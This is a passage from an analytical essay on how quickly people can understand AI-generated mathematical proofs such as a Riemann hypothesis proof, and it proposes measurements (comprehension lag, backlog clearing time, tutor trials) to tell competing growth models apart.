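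A readable proof can also differ from the one a computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof released with it. A reader could understand all of such a written proof without understanding why the verified theorem is true, or could learn an argument that contains a mistake.

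### Results that people understood faster

Three months before the Riemann proof, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's zeros (excluding those at the negative even numbers) are where Riemann expected them to be. The previous record was 41.6 percent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that two of the company's mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a concise note for experts, which Anthropic released with the result. Two outside specialists also examined the paper. Claude had relied on decades of research on the same question, so people who knew that research had less to learn.

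Tao's digestion of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was also faster. The conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere, and the polynomials (u − v², v) undo the map. The conjecture was that polynomials can undo any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. A counterexample is a polynomial map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place. Anyone with algebra software can check the determinant and the two points. Understanding why such a map exists takes more work, but having a definite object to experiment with makes that work easier.

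The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis became simpler even faster. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of a list of variables so that they satisfy a set of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Thirty variables have about a billion combinations, and each extra variable doubles that number. The hypothesis allowed for methods whose work less than doubles with each extra variable, but held that the work must still grow by at least some fixed factor. In work released on October 26, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

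A simpler proof is better evidence of understanding than a shorter Lean file, because simplifying a proof requires identifying which parts of the argument are essential. It is less clear how much AI explanation tools contributed to the improvement, since some arguments are easier to understand than others whatever tools people have. The constant-factor case also predicts this variation, because it allows people to learn quickly when a result depends on only a few new ideas.

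AI tools also helped people understand why another argument was wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. A colleague had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which explained why the approach could not work without a new idea.

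### OpenAI's hundreds of results

On October 6 OpenAI released 377 results, most of them obtained from a single prompt, according to Torres. The Riemann proof had the attention of much of the mathematical world, but most of these results will have to compete for a few specialists' time.

McBurnett downloaded every formal proof in the release and checked that it was consistent, but says he understood none of them. Buzzard pointed out that, as of mid-November, nobody had run the more demanding standard tests on many of the results to confirm that each proof established the theorem as stated. For those results, people were still at Tao's second stage.

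Some explanations exist. The clearest example is for OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on October 19 that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. One success is not enough to estimate what share of the 377 results people understand. If mathematicians unpacked one result a week, the whole release would take them more than seven years. They can work in parallel, but OpenAI released three more results less than three weeks later.

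Other authors are also producing more AI-assisted mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and the true share is probably higher because some authors hide it. Hexagon, a new preprint server, requires contributors to state how much of an AI-written text they understand. Tao thinks nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, a rule that would delay publication of the Riemann proof.

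### How the different positions read these cases

People who expect a constant-factor gain can point to the Riemann proof as a good example of machines working faster than readers can follow. Checking the proof took a day and rewriting it took five, but no one had yet understood the main inequality. Rubinstein's guide grew by about a hundred pages in a day, much faster than anyone could study it.

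Ten days is a very short time to judge this, however. Specialists have often needed years to absorb a major proof, so they could start just as slowly with tools that made them ten times faster, or even with tools that kept improving. The case shows a large difference in speed between the stages of Tao's pipeline, but not how fast the slow stages would have been without AI.

People who expect a higher growth rate can point to the structure of the proof. Jay reports an analysis in which the final argument accounts for 6.6 percent of the original code and the rest builds the tools it needs. Many of those tools are established theories that nobody had added to Mathlib. If they prove useful for other theorems, people who learn them now will learn later results faster, which is what a higher feedback exponent φ would mean. Dehaye's experience fits this. He had worked on the same function fifteen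 years earlier, and within a week he had proposed a specific identity as the next step, though he concedes that it doesn't shorten the current proof on its own.

Alpöge told McBurnett's readers that he expects the argument to become much simpler. This fits a long-held view among mathematicians that great difficulty is a sign they lack the right concepts. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT imagine AI agents that would distill a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can use. (Etingof consults part-time for Anthropic.) So far the rewrite has shortened the code without supplying a concept that lets experts see why the theorem is true. The simpler proofs about 3-SAT better support this position.

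These cases provide little evidence about the tool exponent θ, because better AI produces harder results as well as better explanations. In August, mathematicians at Anthropic could write a short note about Claude's result on zeros. By November, Claude had become much better at mathematics, and nobody could write such a note about its new proof. The new proof may have been harder to explain, so comparing the models' explanations would require asking both to explain the same theorem.

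People who expect human understanding to level off can point to how much a reader of the Riemann proof must already know. If few people can learn the fifty years of number theory behind it, more explanations of the last step will not help everyone else. There is less reason here to fear that people will lose interest once a machine has the answer, since volunteers worked on the proof day and night. That loss of interest may be more likely for the obscure results in OpenAI's release, because explaining them brings little fame.

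In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a formal derivation like this is not a proof if it gives people no insight, however certain its conclusion is. They say that proofs have historically let people grasp ideas and pass them on. A proof also lets a mathematician check a claim personally instead of relying on someone else's word. Human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but a community that understands them can find and repair these.

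They are right that certainty is only part of what mathematicians want. But anyone with a good desktop computer can rerun the shortened Riemann proof in an hour or two, so believing it requires trusting the checking programs, which several groups wrote independently, but not Alpöge or Anthropic. It seems clearer to say that the hypothesis has a proof, but people do not yet understand it. Tao keeps this distinction when he calls an unexplained proof incomplete, because he treats explanation as work still to be done.

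In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and that AI is now separating the two roles. This comparison suggests a less gloomy future than De Toffoli and Duede's title does, since astronomers have learned a great deal from instruments that detect objects too distant for them to see. But AI can already do some of the mathematician's interpreting, which a telescope can't do for an astronomer.

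### Software that works before anyone has studied it

The Riemann proof is also software, and the effort to improve it shows how fast shared code can now change. Dehaye counted more than 6,000 merged pull requests, or proposed changes, in one week. At the peak, contributors merged 460 an hour, about one every eight seconds. No group of people could have studied each change at that speed, but Lean could confirm that the theorem still held.

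Some decisions still needed people. Dehaye describes a disagreement over how to define one of the basic objects. The Lean community was about to follow historical precedent, while other mathematicians might have preferred a different definition. Lean accepts either one, so people had to agree on which to use, and Tao considers this kind of agreement hard to speed up.

Most companies have no formal specification of what their software should do, so they rely on tests and code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise.

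This is good news about the quality of the code. If the firm used to revert 2 of every 100 changes, it would now revert 4 of every 200, so failures would double but the failure rate would stay the same. The number of pull requests is a less reliable measure of output, because developers told to double it could split their work into smaller pieces.

The study is much weaker evidence about understanding. Suppose a developer used to spend five hours a week reviewing ten changes. With twenty changes, the developer has to spend ten hours or cut each review from thirty minutes to fifteen. Shorter reviews would lead to more reverts only if they missed faults that someone noticed later. A change that works but that nobody on the team can explain would not appear in the figures. The lack of understanding matters later, when someone has to modify that code or find a fault in it. In Shen and Tamkin's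 experiment, the developers who had handed their work to AI were worse prepared for this.

AI might also reduce that burden, since a developer can ask a model to explain old code when needed. This would be enough for many programs, but not when a team has to judge whether the explanation is right. The firm's developers doubled their output, but finding out whether their understanding also doubled would require a different test.

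## Measurements that would tell the models apart

Nobody yet tracks how fast people's understanding of AI results is growing. This would be hard to measure because the growth rate depends on the unit used, and a few years of data can fit a one-off gain and a lasting change in that rate equally well.

### The same progress in three units

Suppose a group of people takes an equally hard test every year, and their odds of a right answer double each time.

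| Year | Right answers | Log odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.69 | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 3 | 89% | 2.08 | 8 |
| 4 | 94% | 2.77 | 16 |

The yearly gain shrinks from 17 percentage points to 5, which looks like saturation. Growth is linear in log odds and exponential in odds. All three columns describe the same answers, so no statistical method can determine from them which shape is right.

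The comprehension lag is the same on every scale, as long as people and AI take the same test and people take it unaided.

### Why a few years of data can mislead

Suppose understanding grows 5 percent a year until a new AI tool arrives. The tool might give people a one-off gain of 20 percent, after which growth continues at 5 percent. Or it might give them no immediate gain but raise the growth rate to 10 percent for good. With continuous compounding, as in the earlier equations, a community that starts at 100 points would progress like this:

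| Years after the tool arrives | One-off gain of 20% | Lasting rise to 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 133 | 122 |
| 4 | 147 | 149 |
| 6 | 162 | 182 |
| 10 | 198 | 272 |

The one-off gain stays ahead for ln(1.2)/0.05, or about 3.6 years. The higher growth rate leads by 10 percent only after ln(1.2 × 1.1)/0.05, or about 5.5 years. By then AI reasoning would have doubled 11 times if it doubles every six months, or 22 times if it doubles every three months. *EdgeBench* (2026) found that AI agents' learning speed, measured by how much they improved at a fixed set of tasks in two hours, doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026.

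Comparing growth rates instead of levels would let researchers tell the models apart sooner if the one-off gain arrived all at once, but most tools spread gradually. If the 20 percent gain took four years to arrive, understanding would grow at 9.6 percent a year during that time, and almost nobody could distinguish that from 10 percent.

Experiments can avoid some of this wait by comparing old and new AI models on the same day. Records of what happens to real AI results take longer to collect, but they give more direct evidence of whether human understanding keeps up with AI reasoning.

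### From an AI result to a human account

For each AI result, researchers could record the date it appeared and the date when someone first understood it well enough to explain it and apply it to a new case without AI. If the result was at the AI frontier when it appeared, the time between the two dates is the comprehension lag on the second date.

The models predict very different waits before people understand AI results. With the tenfold tool that never improves, φ = 0, and AI reasoning that doubles every six months, people would need 2 years to understand the hardest results from the end of the first year, 13 years for those from the end of the second, and 60 years for those from the end of the third. If the tool improved and both exponents were 0.5, the wait would settle at about six months. Two years into the study, people would understand the first year's hardest results in the second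 case but not in the first. Exponents between these extremes would take longer to tell apart.

A longer wait could mean that explanations are failing or that AI's results are harder. Researchers should therefore also track how long people need to understand results of matched difficulty from year to year. With a fixed tool and φ = 0, this time would fall once, when the tool arrives, and then stay the same. If φ were 0.5 instead, it would keep falling but ever more slowly. In the earlier example, the first halving takes two years, the second four and the third eight. An improving tool would eventually halve the time at regular intervals, such as every ten months if θ is 0.3, φ is 0.5 and AI doubles every six months. To keep pace with AI, people would have to halve it every six months.

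Problems like those in the First Proof project could help match difficulty, because the project's contributors have already solved them and can judge how hard each one is for people before seeing what AI does with it. Tao reports that the project plans more batches.

Leaving out results that nobody understands yet would make understanding look faster than it is, especially for recent results. For example, a study in December 2026 that averaged only the results people had understood would find that those from October took two months at most. A better measure would be the share of each year's results that people understood within six months, one year and two years.

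The Erdős problems database, an online collection of mathematical problems, is close to the record this test needs. Tao notes that it has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has vouched for, and that some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to check them. Vouching for a proof is closer to verification than to understanding, so the date of understanding would have to come from elsewhere. *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal of research talks, could supply some of these dates, because Tao judges whether someone understands a result by whether they can give a clear expert-level talk on it.

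### The backlog of unexplained results

A field's backlog grows by the number of results that arrive and shrinks by the number people digest. Suppose AI produces 100 results in the first year and doubles its output every year. One community has a fixed tool and can digest 200 results a year. Another can digest only 50 in the first year, but its tool improves enough to double that number every year.

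| Year | Results arriving | Backlog, fixed tool | Years to clear it | Backlog, improving tool | Years to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 1 | 350 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 4 | 750 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2,200 | 11 | 1,550 | 1.9 |

The community with the fixed tool has no backlog for two years and at first looks much better off. By the fifth year, it would need 11 years to catch up even if no more results arrived. The other community's backlog also keeps growing, but the time needed to clear it levels off just below two years. A growing backlog of unexplained results is therefore weak evidence that people are falling behind. The clearing time, which is the backlog divided by the number of results the community currently digests per year, is a better measure.

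Near a ceiling, the number of results people digest each year would fall toward zero, however good the tool was. If understanding were declining, people would also lose the ability to explain results they had once digested, so researchers would have to test people on old results too.

A simple count gives a minor lemma the same weight as the Riemann hypothesis, and many AI results may not be worth understanding. Researchers could instead draw a random sample from a large release, such as OpenAI's 377 results, ask experts which results deserve an explanation, and check every six months how many of those results people can explain.

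*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment on whether people keep what they learn from machines. The experiment compared chains of learners in which each generation learned from the one before. Some chains began with people only, and others included machine agents. The people who learned directly from the machines earned about 405 more reward points than their counterparts in all-human chains. By the last generation, the advantage was about 229 points. Both estimates are imprecise, so the decline may be due to chance, but more than half of the advantage seems to have survived several handovers between people.

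### Successive generations of AI explainer

A randomized trial could estimate the tool exponent θ in months. Researchers would assign similar learners at random to AI models from several generations and have every model explain the same verified results, so that the trial compares how well they explain and leaves out how well they solve. A month later, everyone would take a test without AI. Let M₁ and M₂ be the reasoning ability of an older and a newer model, and let k₁ and k₂ be how fast people learn from them. Then

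θ = ln(k₂/k₁) / ln(M₂/M₁)

If the newer model reasons four times as well and its learners learn 1.5 times as fast, θ is about 0.3. If reasoning ability doubles every six months for two years, the newest model would teach 2.3 times as effectively as the oldest with a θ of 0.3, and four times as effectively with a θ of 0.5. If θ is 0, all the models would teach equally well. Under saturation, each generation would bring a smaller improvement than the one before. Companies retire old models, so the trial should include models with downloadable weights, which researchers can keep.

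The closest existing dataset is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,383 people who practiced for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Some spent an hour with an AI tutor chosen at random from 13. Others had an expert human tutor or watched unrelated videos. Everyone then took a new test without help. This table gives the average gains, adjusted for starting scores, for some of the groups.

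| Tutor | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting | 16.0 |
| Human expert | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 |
| Opus 5 | 12.6 |
| None (unrelated videos) | 7.8 |

Northcutt and colleagues found no detectable difference among the 12 AI tutors that taught both halves of the exam. The newer versions of Gemini Flash and Opus did not teach better than the older ones.

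This fits a θ of 0, but it is weak evidence. The gains from two tutors would have to differ by more than about 3 points to be distinguishable from chance. AI tutoring added about 6 points to what people gained from the videos, so with a θ of 0.3, a full year of AI progress would add only about 3 more points, and the three Gemini models differ by much less than a year of progress. The mathematics in the GRE also stops at high-school level, so a model that can prove new theorems may not teach it much better. A fair test of θ would use material that the older models find hard to explain.

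Newer models may also teach less well because they take longer to think. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, compared with 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini. In the mathematics sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages. Those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. A trial should therefore record reply times, or slow every model to the same speed.

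*StudentBench* tested people immediately, and they could perform quite differently later. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 undergraduates twice. Students learned about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, with or without access to AI. Those with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test that day and 5.1 points higher about a week later, so roughly three-quarters of the gain lasted. The students mostly used one model, GPT-4o, so the trial can't be used to estimate θ, but researchers could repeat it with several models.

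Such trials are rare. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) examined 88 studies of AI tutors and found that only 10 measured human learning directly. Just one tested whether learning lasted or carried over to new material. But longer trials are possible. The paper also describes a five-month high school trial in which adapting the order of practice problems to each student raised scores on an unaided final exam.

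### Novices and experts

Running the same trial with people who know different amounts would help to estimate the feedback exponent φ. Researchers could record how many hours each person needs to reach a fixed standard in a new subject. For example, if people who know twice as much need 29 percent less time, φ is 0.5. Measuring hours avoids having to choose a scale for test scores, but researchers still have to decide what "twice as much" means, perhaps by counting how many results from a prerequisite course each person can use.

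Experts also differ from novices in talent and motivation, so a better design would create the difference in knowledge by teaching a prerequisite to a random half of the participants for several weeks. Researchers would then give everyone an AI explainer for a subject that depends on the prerequisite, and subtract any head start in that subject.

Existing data are mixed on whether people who start with more knowledge gain more. In *StudentBench*, AI tutoring clearly helped the two groups with the lowest starting scores in mathematics, while its benefit for the top group was uncertain. But people in the top group had already answered at least 18 of 27 questions correctly, which left them little room to improve. Contractor and Reyes found that gains tended to be larger for students with higher grades and admission-test scores, but grades and test scores measure ability as well as knowledge.

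### Supplying more explanation

Researchers could test for saturation by randomly assigning people to spend one, two, four or eight hours with an AI explainer on the same result. Gains on any single result will eventually shrink, so it is more useful to test whether a better AI model raises the score at which people level off. Suppose people using an older model level off at 70 percent on an unaided test after four hours. A newer model would raise that score if people reached 85 percent, but would only speed up learning if they reached 70 percent in one hour and then stopped improving.

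Random assignment is essential here because students often practice longest on the skills they find hardest. In one college computer science dataset that Lee and colleagues reanalyzed, students gained 0.157 log odds per attempt on skills they practiced ten times or fewer, but only 0.013 on skills they practiced more often. This gap could reflect strong saturation or harder skills, since nobody assigned the amount of practice. The public *StudentBench* data have the same limitation because students chose how many messages to send and how many problems to attempt.

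### Famous results and harder results

A famous result attracts more readers, who will understand it sooner even if the explanations are no better. Suppose 200 people take a month to understand one result, and two people take a year to understand another. The first result took a twelfth of the time but more than eight times the work (200 person-months compared with 24). Studies of lags and backlogs should therefore report hours of work as well as dates.

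Digestion can also slow down while explanation tools are improving, if mathematicians digest the easiest results first and the remaining backlog gets harder. Researchers could check for this by having new learners study the same few theorems every year with that year's AI. If those learners get faster while the backlog grows, the tools are still improving and the remaining results have become harder.

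### Feeling that one understands

Surveys would be a much easier way to measure understanding, but people often think they understand more than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard test of this, developed by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. People rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. For some of the devices, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures, so readers' own ratings may overstate how well they understand an explained proof.

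Experts can also have illusions of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most likely. He calculated the right answer, but the reason he gave would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. Shiffrin and colleagues also describe an illusion in which people know they don't fully understand something but assume the best experts do. A whole field could make this mistake about an AI-generated proof if every specialist assumed somebody else had followed the difficult part.

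AI can strengthen the illusion. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments in which about 500 people answered questions from an American law school admission test and earned extra money for judging their own performance accurately. In the first experiment, participants with ChatGPT thought they had got about 17 of 20 questions right but averaged about 13, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that students who had practiced with unrestricted AI later did worse on an exam without it and did not realize it.

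Users could even give the wrong explanations higher ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that AI-written explanations of charts raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. But in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users gave the highest ratings to explanations unrelated to how the AI had reached its answer. People became worse at noticing wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing.

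Not all AI users have this illusion. Those in Contractor and Reyes's trial estimated their gains fairly accurately, while students who had not used AI expected it to help more than it did. The users may have learned what the tool could do by using it and then taking a test without it.

Newton's mistake suggests a test for mathematics. After reading an explanation of a theorem, people would judge whether each of ten altered versions is true. AI could write the versions, and a proof checker could confirm the answers. Someone who guessed would get nine or more right about 1 percent of the time. People should also rate their own understanding before and after the test, because a widening gap between ratings and scores would show that explanations were becoming more persuasive without teaching more.

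### What each model predicts

The table sets the tests against the main positions. The second column assumes a tool that has stopped improving and a φ below 1.

| Test | Constant-factor gain | Higher growth rate | Saturation | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag for the hardest AI results | Grows by almost a year per year | Grows more slowly, holds steady or shrinks | Grows by almost a year per year | Grows by more than a year per year |
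| Time to digest results of matched difficulty | Falls once, then stays flat or falls ever more slowly | Keeps halving at regular intervals | Stops falling, then rises near the ceiling | Rises |
| Time to clear the backlog | Grows without limit | Grows more slowly, and levels off if people keep pace | Grows without limit as digestion slows | Grows without limit, and people lose results they once understood |
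| Successive AI models, delayed unaided test | Newer models teach no faster | Each generation teaches faster by a similar factor | Improvements shrink toward zero | People with AI score below those without it |
| Novices and experts | Experts learn no faster, or only somewhat faster | Experts learn much faster, or θ is high enough to make up for it | Experts gain less as they near the ceiling | Each new group of learners starts out knowing less |
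| More hours of explanation | Gains stop at the same level with old and new AI | Better AI keeps raising the level where gains stop | Gains stop at the same level with old and new AI | More help lowers unaided scores |
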